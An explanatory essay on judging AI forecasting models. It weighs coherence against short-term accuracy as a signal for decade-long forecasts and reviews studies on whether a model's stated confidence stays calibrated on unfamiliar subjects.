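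An uncertain answer is often right for events decades away, so requiring a yes or no to every question isn't the remedy. An evaluator can instead ask for probabilities, which make a model state how uncertain it is. The evaluator can also report how often each model gives a definite answer, and compare coherence only between models that do so about equally often.

### Is coherence the best signal for long horizons?

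FutureSearch argues that consistency is currently the best signal of which forecasting agents to trust on horizons too long to test. The usual way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends. Testing ten-year forecasts this way would require a model trained only on data at least ten years old, and no current model meets that requirement. Waiting is slow even for shorter-term questions. According to FutureSearch, Good Judgment's professional superforecasters accumulated only 554 resolved questions in eight years.

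A single false assumption can make a whole set of forecasts coherent but wrong. A model that overestimates economic growth will also overestimate incomes, energy use and tax revenue, and its forecasts will still fit together. This weakens FutureSearch's other argument, that forecasts which each look reasonable are unlikely to be coherent but wrong because they would all have to be wrong in a coordinated way. Such errors also grow over time. Assuming growth of 3% a year when the real figure is 2% makes the forecast economy less than 0.1% too large after a month, but about 22% too large after 20 years. FutureSearch's own evidence comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months, when such errors have had little time to grow.

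An evaluator could instead measure accuracy on similar questions whose answers can be checked, such as forecasts for the next three months. This measures forecasting skill directly, but accuracy at three months may not carry over to ten years. The evaluator can measure coherence on the ten-year questions themselves, but has to assume that it goes with accuracy there.

No study described here compares coherence with short-term accuracy as a predictor of long-term accuracy, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Paleka and colleagues' data, coherence predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than a general-knowledge test did. But short-term forecasting is closer to long-term forecasting than general knowledge is to forecasting, so short-term accuracy would probably have been a better predictor than that test. In people, past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. FutureSearch's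 claim is therefore plausible only if "available" excludes short-term track records. The company also says it wouldn't rely on any single number for forecasts a decade ahead.

Training on about 50,000 questions about recent news made Chandak and colleagues' model more coherent in its forecasts about events up to 2028. Coherence improved by 44% on Paleka and colleagues' betting measure and by 19% on their other measure. It is too early to tell whether those forecasts also became more accurate.

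An evaluator can combine a model's short-term record with a coherence check. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being reliable on long-term questions, based on its short-term record. If the pass rates of 90% for reliable models and 60% for unreliable ones hold among models with similar records, passing a coherence check on the long-term questions raises this chance to 78%. If the by-product view is right and the record already captures the model's ability, the chance stays at 70%.

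### Whether a model's confidence carries over

A model's own confidence is another possible guide to how far to trust each answer, provided the model is well calibrated. But an accurate model isn't necessarily well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a random guesser with well-calibrated confidence.

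Measuring calibration also requires an answer key, so on uncheckable questions a user has to hope that it carries over from other subjects. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does in GPT-4.1-mini. They trained the model to state its confidence on three sets of questions, then tested it on new questions from those sets and on three unfamiliar subjects. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

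| Test questions | Calibration error before | After | Right ranked above wrong before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 61 | 4 | 52 | 67 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 75 | 6 | 53 | 77 |
| Trivia (trained) | 42 | 8 | 75 | 86 |
| Medicine (new) | 23 | 18 | 71 | 75 |
| Law (new) | 33 | 20 | 58 | 63 |
| Popular misconceptions (new) | 10 | 18 | 67 | 73 |

The training nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar subjects. On new ones, the error fell by 5 points in medicine and 13 in law but rose by 8 for popular misconceptions. The model got somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on all three. The gains didn't carry over to a different way of expressing confidence, and training the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right didn't improve the confidence it stated for single answers. Training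 on both tasks together worked better on the new subjects than training on either one alone.

Other studies also find partial transfer. Chandak and colleagues' training on news forecasts improved calibration on tests of facts, science and general knowledge. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on graduate-level science and trivia, though it describes calibration on unfamiliar subjects as still challenging. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to read a model's confidence from its internal activity. The method transferred across question sets that required similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

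Transfer can work in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to models' confidence on a set of school mathematics problems, and these also helped on a harder set, but corrections fitted on the harder set usually worsened calibration on the easier set. Matching the difficulty of the real questions therefore matters for confidence as well as coherence.

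The confidence signal that transfers best between subjects may be a measure of consistency. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared three signals by fitting a correction on one subject and applying it to others. All three improved calibration on every pair of subjects, but semantic uncertainty, which usually means how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, gave the largest and steadiest gains.

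In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, agreement between a model's answers indicated which ones were more likely to be right, but estimating how likely required an answer key. They asked the model each question repeatedly, measured how often it gave the same answer, and used an answer key to convert that share into a probability of being right, which they trained the model to report. When they skipped the conversion and trained the model to report the raw share, it ranked its answers just as well, but its calibration error on the trained subjects was 27 points higher on average.
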